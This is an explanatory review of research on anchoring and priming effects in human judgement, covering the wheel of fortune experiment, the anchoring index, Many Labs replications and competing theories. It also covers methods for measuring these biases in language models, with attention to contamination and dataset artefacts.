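# Anchoring and priming in human judgement and in language models

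## What anchoring and priming are, and how each is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand, called the anchor. A buyer who sees a house advertised for 400,000 dollars will tend to value it higher than if the advertisement had said 300,000. Priming is the effect of an earlier stimulus, the prime, on how someone processes or answers a later one, the target. People recognise the word "cat" slightly faster after reading "dog" than after reading "bus". Psychologists have widely studied both effects in experiments since the 1970s, and in the 2020s researchers began running the same tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

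Some theories treat anchoring as a kind of priming. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, argues that a person asked whether a quantity is above 65% considers the possibility that it is 65% and recalls facts that fit. On this account, the anchor acts as a prime because it makes those facts easier to recall when the person makes an estimate. The evidence is mixed. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, the results fitted this account less well than the older idea that people start at the anchor and adjust too little. Anchoring and priming also have separate experimental traditions, with different tasks and units of measurement.

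### Anchoring experiments

In the standard anchoring task, a participant says whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, the anchor, and then estimates the quantity. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, give two typical items: whether the Rio Grande is longer or shorter than 5,000 miles, and whether the United States has more or fewer than 100 births a day. The true values are 1,885 miles and 10,267 births a day.

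Experimenters randomly assign participants to see a high or a low anchor. People differ in what they know about rivers, but random assignment spreads those differences across both groups, so a large gap between the groups' estimates is probably due to the anchor. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as high or low. For *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman had a calibration group estimate each quantity without an anchor, and set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. This also let them pool questions about different quantities, because they could express every anchored estimate as a percentile.

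Anchors can be informative or irrelevant, depending on where they seem to come from. An asking price is informative because a reasonable judge could treat it as evidence of what a house is worth. An irrelevant anchor carries no information about the quantity being estimated, like the number from a wheel of fortune in the best-known experiment, from 1974. Mussweiler and colleagues advise experimenters to stress that the numbers are random, since participants may otherwise take the anchor as a hint. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) applies the distinction to models by presenting the same numbers either as output from an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable reference source.

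The usual measure of the pull is the anchoring index:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did. In a study described by Mussweiler and colleagues, experienced trial judges read the same case with a sentencing demand of either 34 or 12 months. Those given the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. If the median sentences were also 8 months apart, the index would be 8/(34 − 12), or about 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical human value at around 0.4 to 0.6.

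Researchers do not all compute the index in the same way, which makes it risky to compare values across papers. Huang and colleagues take its absolute value, so a model whose estimates move away from the anchors scores the same as one whose estimates move towards them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* uses logarithms:

$$\text{log anchoring index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

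This version compares ratios instead of differences, which suits questions whose answers range from a handful to many millions. In the paper, the anchors are the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. For a true value of 300, the anchors are 450 and 200, and respective estimates of 330 and 270 would give a log index of about 0.25.

The index describes a group's answers to a question but is a poor guide to individuals. Röseler and colleagues collected 41 studies, with 9,825 participants in all, that asked each person several anchoring questions. They scored how strongly the anchor affected each answer and correlated the scores across questions. The average correlation was only about 0.13, so how strongly one anchor affects a person barely predicts how strongly another will.

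### Priming experiments

A semantic priming experiment compares responses to the same target after a related and an unrelated prime. In a common version, the lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters and press a key to show whether it is a word. If they respond faster to "cat" after "dog" than after "bus", the difference in response time is the priming effect. The effect is small. *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, by Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, cites a difference of 23 to 25 milliseconds from an earlier large project in English.

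Choosing the related pairs is the hard part. Buchanan and colleagues point out that researchers used to pick pairs that looked similar and keep those that gave the expected result in a pilot study, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Researchers can instead define relatedness in advance, for instance by how many features two things share or how often their names appear in similar contexts. The context measure needs care with language models, because they learn from such patterns.

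Structural priming is the tendency to reuse a recently encountered sentence structure. A speaker who has just heard "the girl gave a book to the boy" is more likely to say "the man sent a letter to the bank" instead of "the man sent the bank a letter". Researchers measure this by counting how often speakers use each form. Behavioural priming, which many psychologists call social priming, is the claimed effect of incidental words or images on later actions. Researchers measure the action itself, such as how fast people walk after reading words associated with old age.

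The terms used in the language-model literature can be misleading. Huang and colleagues call the two-step anchoring task "semantic priming" and use "numerical priming" for an unrelated number placed before a question. Both are anchoring tests, and neither measures what Buchanan and colleagues measured.

### Effect size and replication

Milliseconds and months in prison have no common scale. A standardised effect size creates one by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

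$$d = \frac{\text{mean of group 1} - \text{mean of group 2}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

This is Cohen's *d*. Hedges' *g* is nearly the same, but corrects for small samples. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature rather than relying on textbook thresholds for small, medium and large effects.

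The broadest figure for anchoring comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others). It found an average *g* of 0.825 across 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors. If estimates follow a bell curve, this means the average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. But individual results varied far more than chance would explain. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random or people came across it only incidentally, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of an irrelevant anchor.

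Replication means running a study again to see whether the result recurs. A close replication follows the original method as exactly as possible to test that particular finding, while a conceptual replication deliberately changes the method to see how far the idea extends. A replication is commonly considered successful if its result is in the same direction as the original and statistically significant, which roughly means that such a result would be rare if there were no effect.

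By that standard, semantic and behavioural priming have fared very differently. Buchanan and colleagues found semantic priming in a study of 25,163 participants across 19 languages. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) gathered 70 close replications of behavioural priming and found that 17% succeeded, including none of the 52 by independent teams. The claim that "dog" speeds up responses to "cat" and the claim that priming changes walking speed therefore need to be judged on separate evidence.

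### How a language model yields data

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a number. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Researchers have two main ways of collecting data from this process.

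One way to measure anchoring in a language model is to sample many answers. Huang and colleagues asked a model each two-step question 100 times with the high anchor and 100 times with the low one, then compared the median estimates. The model first had to reply "Higher" or "Lower", and that reply stayed in the conversation when they asked for an estimate.

The other is to read the probabilities directly. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, gave six small open models a prompt containing the anchor, the comparison question and the request for an estimate, and then scored every answer from 0% to 100%. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. After rescaling the 101 values so that they added up to 1, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the average answer that they implied:

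$$\text{expected answer} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} i \, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the rescaled probability of the answer $i$%. The anchoring effect is the expected answer after the high anchor minus the expected answer after the low one. This method can detect shifts too small to show up in a few sampled answers, but it requires the probabilities, which companies often withhold for their commercial models. It also skips a step of the human procedure, since the model never answers the comparison question.

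Researchers can test the same model with a high anchor, a low anchor and a control prompt (the same question with no anchor or prime), because a model can start afresh each time. A person would remember the earlier anchor. However, a hundred answers from one model can't be treated as answers from a hundred participants. And when a model gives almost the same answer every time, even a trivial shift can produce an enormous Cohen's *d*, because *d* divides the shift by the standard deviation. The anchoring index avoids this second problem because its formula doesn't include the spread of the answers.

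Priming is also difficult to test in language models because they have no reaction time in the human sense. A standard model does about the same amount of computation for an expected word as for a surprising one. Researchers therefore often measure probability instead of speed, and test whether "cat" is more likely after "dog" than after "bus". This is a reasonable substitute, but it measures how well a word fits its context, and a model could show the effect simply because "dog" and "cat" often occur together in its training text.

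A model's stage of training also matters. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives, and may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning, a later stage, teaches the model to follow requests. GPT-2, one of the models in *Anchors in the Machine*, had only pretraining, while Huang and colleagues tested models tuned to respond to users. A difference between the two studies' results could come from the tuning as easily as from the method.

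### What a shift in a model's answers can mean

If a model gives higher estimates after high anchors than after low ones, the most modest conclusion is that its outputs shift as people's do. Researchers can establish this by testing the model on enough questions with high anchors, low anchors and a control prompt.

Calling the shift a bias implies that it departs from a norm of good judgement. An irrelevant anchor carries no information about the quantity, so the index should be 0. A sensible judge would move towards an informative anchor, by an amount that depends on how reliable the source is and how much the judge already knows. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* therefore subtracts the index for random numbers from the index for the reliable source, to see whether a model gives more weight to the better evidence. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found that OpenAI's open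 model gpt-oss-120B showed no anchoring on familiar facts and almost total anchoring on invented quantities. Bose points out that the second result is what one would expect from a rational judge with only one signal to go on.

A still stronger claim is that the shift has the same cause in models as in people. Matching scores cannot establish this, and Valencia-Clavijo explicitly declines to infer it from them. Researchers still dispute the cause in people, so there is no agreed mechanism to match. A model might also get a human-like score because its training data included descriptions of the experiment, which participants in the original studies could not have read.

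That is contamination, which means that the training data contains the test, its answers or descriptions of its expected result. Contamination can distort a score in either direction, because a model may ignore the anchor if it has memorised the correct answer, or reproduce the famous finding if it has memorised that instead. For this reason, Valencia-Clavijo left the 1974 question out of the totals, though the study ran it as a check on the method.

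A dataset artefact is a result that comes from how someone made the training data or the test items, not from the tendency the test is meant to measure. For example, quiz writers may tend to ask "more or less than X?" with an X fairly close to the truth. A model trained on enough quizzes could then learn to answer near X, and would look anchored mainly because of how quizzes are written. Bose used invented commodities to reduce overlap with the training data, but a question about an invented commodity gives a model nothing except the anchor to base its answer on.

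## The wheel of fortune experiment and what later studies made of it

In the best-known anchoring experiment, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin and stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The wheel looked random, but the experimenters had secretly rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65, as *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* recounts. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65:

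$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} = \frac{20}{55} \approx 0.36$$

Estimates moved a little over a third as far as the anchors did, although an irrelevant anchor should not have moved them at all. Tversky and Kahneman also found that paying people for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman reported no estimates from people who hadn't seen the wheel, so we can't tell how much each anchor contributed to the 20-point gap. If people would have answered 25% anyway, the high number caused the whole gap.

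The demonstration also seems to work in simpler forms. According to a reader's comment on *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the statistician Andrew Gelman used it in class with slips of paper in place of the wheel. Each student got a slip with a number and a note that a computer had chosen it at random. Gelman reportedly found that the estimates generally shifted in the expected direction, though a secondhand report of a classroom exercise is weak evidence.

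Tversky and Kahneman thought that people could also supply their own anchors. They gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. Five seconds is too short to finish the multiplication, so a student might do the first few steps and guess the rest. After four numbers, the ascending product is 24 and the descending product is 1,680. Tversky and Kahneman therefore predicted that both groups would guess too low, and that the ascending group would guess lower. The median estimates were 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

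A partial product is a different kind of anchor from the number on the wheel. It is a sensible place to start, because the answer must be at least that large, but people err by stopping too soon. Theories of anchoring address why they do. Of the two anchors, only the wheel is relevant to whether a meaningless number can shift a judgement.

### Making anchors comparable

The index depends partly on which anchors the experimenter picks. Jacowitz and Kahneman took theirs from the percentiles of unanchored answers, so the anchors were about equally extreme whether the question concerned miles or people. They gave 156 students at the University of California, Berkeley, questionnaires about 15 quantities.

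One question was about the length of the Mississippi River. Without an anchor, the median estimate was 800 miles. It was 300 miles among students who first considered whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 miles among those who considered 2,000 miles. The medians of the two anchored groups differed by 1,200 miles and the anchors by 1,930, so the index is about 0.62. Comparison with the unanchored group shows that each anchor had a strong effect, which the 1974 experiment could not have shown. The low anchor moved the median 500 of the 730 miles from 800 down to 70, and the high anchor moved it 700 of the 1,200 miles from 800 up to 2,000.

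Across the 15 questions, the mean index was about 0.49, so a typical estimate moved roughly half as far as the anchors. This is higher than the 0.36 from the wheel, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. Nobody told the Berkeley students that the numbers were random, and an unexplained number in a question can be a reasonable hint. The Mississippi is about 2,300 miles long, so students influenced by the high anchor gave more accurate estimates. The study showed that numbers in a question strongly influence estimates, but it was not designed to show that this influence is irrational.

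### Replications and pooled data

The largest direct check came from the first Many Labs project, in which dozens of research teams ran the same set of psychology experiments. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, reported results from 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 25 of them in the United States. The teams used four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions and made one change to the procedure. They told participants whether the quantity was above or below the anchor instead of asking them. For example, they told some participants that Chicago had more than 200,000 people and others that it had fewer than 5 million.

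| Question | Low and high anchors | Average estimate after low anchor | Average estimate after high anchor | Index | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100; 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000; 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000; 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
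| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500; 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

The values of *d* come from Klein and colleagues, and the average estimates come from the project's raw data, as compiled for *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*. The indices here use averages instead of medians. All four effects were statistically significant in all 36 samples, which was true of no other effect in the project.

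All four effects were larger than the original study's *d* of 0.93, which is surprising because replications usually find smaller effects than the originals. But the LessWrong essay compares the raw estimates and finds that the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was smaller than in 1995 on every question. Both can be true because *d* divides the gap by the spread of the answers. Telling people that Chicago has fewer than 5 million residents rules out the most extreme guesses, which probably reduced the spread. Klein and colleagues also explain that the original 0.93 comes from an average correlation across 15 questions in a study that tested people repeatedly, while their study compares separate groups. The indices are a better basis for comparison, and their average of 0.41 is fairly close to the 1995 figure.

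The change in wording also made the anchors informative. One group was told that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and the other that it is lower than 45,500 feet, and both statements are true. Many Labs confirmed that anchors strongly affect people's estimates, but it is therefore a weak test of whether people are wrong to follow them.

The effects also differed between samples by more than chance would produce, most of all for Chicago. Klein and colleagues suggest that participants in some samples knew more about Chicago, Everest or the distance to New York. Whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or inside or outside the United States, made little difference.

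Many Labs used only four questions. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) covers 412 questions, with 88,914 individual estimates from 21,359 participants in 96 studies. It records whether each anchor was explicitly random, unexplained, relevant to the question or generated by the participant, and whether the study asked for a comparison. These details make the dataset useful for comparing human answers with results from models. Researchers can also analyse the individual answers, whereas most anchoring papers report only summary statistics.

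The dataset includes a score for each answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{estimate} - \text{anchor}}{\text{true value} - \text{anchor}}$$

An answer equal to the anchor scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1. Suppose someone sees an anchor of 5,000 miles for the Rio Grande, whose true length is 1,885 miles, and answers 3,000. The score is −2,000/−3,115, or about 0.64. A higher score means less anchoring, which is the reverse of the anchoring index. The score reflects knowledge as well as anchoring, because someone who knows the river's length will score 1 regardless of the anchor. This may partly explain why one person's scores on different questions were so weakly related in the meta-analysis for which Röseler and colleagues first built the dataset.

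Röseler and colleagues found no difference in anchoring between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered studies and others, but *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found extensive publication bias across a much larger literature of 2,601 effects. This could be because Röseler's dataset consists of studies whose raw data was available, including some unpublished ones, and people who share their data may also be more careful in other ways. The average effect in *Fifty Years* remained large after correction, so publication bias can't account for anchoring as a whole, though it could still account for some of the more striking claims about arbitrary numbers.

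### Social security numbers and prices

Unlike the length of a river, what a person would pay for a bottle of wine is a matter of preference, and economists usually assume that preferences are fairly stable. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec challenged that assumption in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then gave the highest price they would pay. They had a reason to be honest because, depending on chance and their answers, they might have to buy the product.

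Students with higher digits offered more for every product. Those with digits in the top fifth of the range would pay an average of about 56 dollars for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about 16 dollars. If the digits were spread evenly, the two groups' anchors were about 80 dollars apart, which implies an index of around 0.5. This effect is as large as the one in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, even though the digits had nothing to do with keyboards.

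Later studies have produced mixed results. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* describes a 2010 replication by Bergman and colleagues in Sweden, with a very similar design and fairly similar results. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tested 79 students in Los Angeles and found no effect. They used a visibly random procedure to generate the anchors and asked for selling prices instead of buying prices. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of Ariely's experiments, in which people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The anchor's effect was much weaker than in the original.

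Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, made it especially clear that the anchor was random. Participants watched dice determine a price between 0 and 9.90 euros, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and later gave the lowest price they would accept. The researchers had planned to test whether trading in a market would reduce anchoring, but they found no anchoring to begin with.

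One explanation is that participants treat a number as a hint unless it is obviously random. The studies with the clearest effects used social security digits, which don't look random, while the failed studies used visibly random procedures. The direct evidence for this explanation is mixed. In a 1999 study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson that used social security numbers, about 34% of participants said they had thought the anchors were informative. Yet, according to the LessWrong essay, the anchor's correlation with prices was four times weaker among those people than among the rest. If mistaken trust in the number caused the effect, the effect should have been strongest among the people who admitted to that trust. However, people may be poor judges of what influenced them.

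Small samples are another likely reason for the disagreement. A study of 79 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 more often than it would detect it, so two studies of this size could easily disagree even if the effect is real. In *Anchoring in economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than the early papers had reported. Non-random anchors had larger effects. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) also contrast the inconsistent results on prices with the consistent results on factual questions.

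According to the LessWrong essay, there is probably no real-world situation in which anyone can be confident that people will anchor on irrelevant information. That is a reasonable warning against relying on Ariely's result, but the pooled evidence is more favourable to anchoring than the essay's handful of replications. An effect can be real on average but too small, or too sensitive to the procedure, to appear in every study.

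### Loaded dice and prison sentences

Experts working in their own field might do better than students guessing about rivers, who lose nothing by being wrong. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested German legal professionals with sentencing demands from increasingly irrelevant sources. In one experiment, the demand came from someone with no standing in the case. In another, the researchers told participants that the demand was random.

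In the best-known version, participants read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in months. The dice were loaded to total either 3 or 9. Participants then considered whether the sentence should be higher or lower than this number, and chose a sentence. Those who rolled a 3 gave around 5 months on average, and those who rolled a 9 gave around 8, which puts the index between 0.4 and 0.5. Experience and expertise did not reduce the effect.

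This result is hard to explain as a reasonable use of evidence, since the participants had produced the number by rolling dice themselves. It is also hard to reconcile with the wine experiment, where dice had no effect. However, the wine prices had financial consequences, while the sentences were for a case on paper. The dice also represented a prosecutor's demand, which judges are used to taking seriously, and they may have given the number some weight out of habit.

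The evidence on whether financial incentives reduce anchoring is mixed. *Fifty Years* associates incentives with smaller anchoring effects, but it compares studies that differ in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied incentives within a preregistered experiment and found that they made little or no difference, much as Tversky and Kahneman had reported in 1974.

Other studies support the broader claim that numbers influence legal judgements. A 2021 meta-analysis by Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues, which Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises, covered 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average *d* was 0.58 in studies with an unanchored control group and 0.91 in those without one. One would expect this gap if the first figure compares anchored people with unanchored people and the second compares high anchors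 with low ones, which counts the pull of both. The meta-analysis also found some evidence of publication bias, and preliminary signs that the anchor's relevance and the participants' legal expertise may affect the result. It gives good reason to think that a prosecutor's actual demand affects sentences. There is less evidence that dice rolls do, and it comes largely from the original experiments.

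### Numbers that nobody is asked to compare

In every experiment so far, the researchers either asked participants to consider the anchor as a possible answer or told them how it related to the true value. If anchoring worked without this step, any number people happened to see could affect their judgements. For example, the price on a passing bus could change what someone would pay for lunch.

Timothy Wilson and colleagues looked for such an effect in 1996 and called it basic anchoring. In one experiment, students copied out pages of numbers around 4,500, supposedly for an unrelated task. They then estimated how many students at their university would develop cancer in the next 40 years, and gave higher estimates than students who had copied words. Wilson and colleagues proposed that a number will act as an anchor if people simply give it enough attention. In another experiment, they warned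 people that a number they saw might contaminate their estimates of how many doctors were in the local phone book. These people still gave higher estimates than a control group that had not seen the number.

Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman reached a more cautious conclusion in their 2002 paper, *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect*. They found basic anchoring under some conditions, but minor changes to the procedure made it disappear. The standard two-step task, by contrast, still produces anchoring when researchers change the topic, the wording, the anchors or the participants.

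Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, made the bolder claim that a number can affect people's estimates even when they don't have to do anything with it. They reported three studies, and in two of them the number was part of a name and nobody mentioned it. In one, people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. In the other, people expected a larger share of a new phone's sales to come from their own market when the phone was called the P97 than when it was called the P17.

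These findings have not held up. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the phone study with a far larger sample. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the result as *d* = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.09, compared with 0.30 in the original. If estimates follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.30 means that the average person in the high-number group gives a higher estimate than about 62% of the low-number group. A *d* of 0.04 lowers that to under 52%, close to the 50% expected if the number had no effect. The interval excludes any effect close to the original, so this result is much more informative than a small study's failure to find one.

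Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, ran three studies based on the restaurant experiment and found no significant effect of the number in the name. They also gave participants standard anchoring tasks, in which people had to think about the number, and found the usual strong effects. This makes it difficult to blame the null result on careless participants or a poorly run experiment. FORRT's record *Seemingly incidental anchoring* lists the Shanks studies as a failed replication of a 2014 paper on incidental numbers and what consumers will pay.

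The most extreme version of the claim is that numbers can anchor people's judgements even when they flash on a screen too briefly to be noticed. Two research groups reported this subliminal anchoring in 2005 and 2006. In *Evidence against Subliminal Anchoring* (2021), Röseler, Schütz and colleagues described two close, preregistered replications with large samples, and both failed.

### What a number needs in order to act as an anchor

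Anchoring can occur without a comparison question. Many Labs left the question out and still found large effects, but it gave participants a statement connecting the number to the quantity, such as "Everest is higher than 2,000 feet". Shanks and colleagues say that people need to think explicitly about the anchor, which fits this result better. Asking for a comparison is one reliable way to make people do that, unlike printing a number on a restaurant's sign.

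The link between the number and the quantity being estimated also has to be fairly specific. Oppenheimer (2008) describes an experiment by Strack and Mussweiler in which an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate changed people's estimates of its height, but had a much smaller effect on estimates of its width. If mere exposure to the number caused the effect, it should have changed both estimates about equally, since both are lengths of the same monument. *Fifty Years* likewise found that anchors from a different dimension had smaller effects or none.

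The plausibility of the anchor seems to matter less. Strack and Mussweiler asked people whether Gandhi had died before or after the age of 9, or before or after the age of 140. Neither age was believable, but the average estimates were 50 and 67. That 17-year gap is considerable, even though the anchoring index is only 17/131, or about 0.13, mainly because the anchors were so far apart.

Anchoring also depends on how much people already know. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2022) reports 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, using tasks such as counting dots and pricing hotel rooms. People perceive large quantities less precisely than small ones, so the researchers increased the quantities to make people more uncertain, and anchoring effects grew. The metastudy also found smaller effects among people who felt they knew more about the question. Many Labs may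 show the same pattern, since the index was lowest for the distance between two familiar American cities.

Anchoring is therefore very robust when people are unsure of a quantity and have to consider whether a given number could be its value. Even an obviously random number can influence their estimates then, as the wheel and the judges' dice suggest, but the effect is smaller on average and less reliable, and for prices it sometimes disappears. When a number is merely present, the best evidence indicates an effect close to zero. Tests on language models need to distinguish between considering a number as a possible answer and merely seeing it. Huang and colleagues' "numerical priming" task, which puts an unrelated number before a question, is closer to Studio 97 than to the wheel of fortune, so a model that ignored the number would behave much as people do.

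## Why people's estimates stay near the anchor

Psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring. There are five main explanations, and each has some evidence for it and at least one result it struggles to explain. The anchor might change where people start looking for an answer, which facts they remember, how large other numbers seem, or what they think the experimenter is hinting at. The fifth explanation is that stopping near the anchor is a sensible way to save effort.

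### Stopping too soon

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich developed Tversky and Kahneman's idea of insufficient adjustment. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), they attribute it to people settling for the first plausible value they reach. People move a little way from the anchor, check whether the new number seems plausible, and keep going until it does. Someone who thinks a river could be anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000 miles long will stop at around 1,000 when adjusting up from an anchor of 500 miles, and at around 2,000 when adjusting down from 4,000.

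The clearest cases involve anchors that people think of themselves. Many Americans don't know when George Washington became president, but they know the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776, so they can start there and adjust to a later year. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich asked participants how they reached their answers. Participants mentioned adjusting from their own anchors, but not from numbers the experimenter supplied. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) showed that adjustments from people's own anchors do tend to fall short. Epley and Gilovich concluded that an experimenter's anchor must work in some other way. Offering money for accuracy seemed to confirm this, because it moved people further from their own anchors but not from the experimenter's.

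Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, found another reason for the difference. Someone who starts from 1776 knows that the answer is later, but someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles may not know whether to adjust up or down. Trying harder won't necessarily take that person further from the anchor, since they may decide that their first guess already went too far.

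To test this, the researchers asked 249 students ten questions with anchors and offered some of them the chance to win 100 dollars for accuracy. They asked half the students whether each answer was above or below the anchor, and told the other half which it was. The prize reduced anchoring on all ten questions among the students who were told the direction, but made no difference among those who were asked. Being told the direction also reduced anchoring in itself, with an average anchoring index of 0.32 for the students who were told and 0.51 for those who were asked.

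In another experiment, Simmons and colleagues tested whether people adjust differently from an anchor they thought of themselves when they are unsure which way to move. Some participants estimated the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human, and others the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both groups tended to start from normal human temperature, but only the first could be sure that the answer was higher. When the researchers offered a prize for accuracy and allowed revisions, the first group moved further from the anchor and the bobcat group moved back towards it. This is good evidence that people can adjust from an anchor whether they thought of it themselves or were given it, and that earlier studies missed this because extra effort moved some people away from the anchor and others towards it.

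If adjustment takes time, hurried people should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total and found no effect of time in any of them (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025). The most direct test set a time limit on each of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. Participants showed the usual anchoring effect, but the time limit did not make it stronger.

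The other three studies are less convincing. Two used unfamiliar tasks in which anchoring largely disappeared. In the third, one group had two minutes to estimate the lengths of 30 rivers, while the other had no time limit. But most people in the hurried group answered only 12 to 17 questions, so they spent about 7 to 10 seconds on each, compared with about 9 in the other group. They also reported feeling barely more pressure than the other group. Adjustment might also take a fraction of a second, in which case none of these limits would have interrupted it. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the theory but still think that some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation.

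Some of the older supporting evidence has also weakened. In 2006, Epley and Gilovich reported that warning people about anchoring made them adjust further from their own anchors, but that result came from only 48 people. FORRT's catalogue entry on the paper, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists a 2021 replication that found evidence against this effect. A 2024 replication found robust anchoring, but neither warnings nor a distracting mental task changed its strength.

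### Remembering facts that fit the anchor

Adjustment also doesn't easily explain why plausible anchors affect estimates. Someone who thinks a river could be 1,000 to 2,000 miles long has no obvious reason to move away from an anchor of 1,400. But in a 1987 experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, prices between 65,900 and 83,900 dollars, all believable, influenced people's valuations of a house listed at 74,900.

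Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), proposed that the anchor instead primes facts that fit it. They called this selective accessibility. To judge whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, a person might picture it crossing the whole United States from north to south. If the anchor is 200 miles, the person need only picture it crossing Louisiana. Either picture would still be fresh when the person makes an estimate.

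The Brandenburg Gate experiment tested this idea. Some participants compared the gate's height with either 150 or 25 metres, then estimated its height or width. Others answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. The average answers after high and low anchors were 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions concerned the same dimension, but only 0.24 apart when the dimension changed. This fits the theory well, because facts about the gate's height are of little use for judging its width. But each group had only eight people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

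In a second experiment, participants compared the average winter temperature in the Antarctic with −20°C or −50°C, and some then estimated the winter temperature in Hawaii. The higher anchor led to lower estimates for Hawaii, the reverse of the usual effect. Strack and Mussweiler argue that when two places are so different, people judge the second by contrast with what they have just recalled about the first. These groups also had only eight people each.

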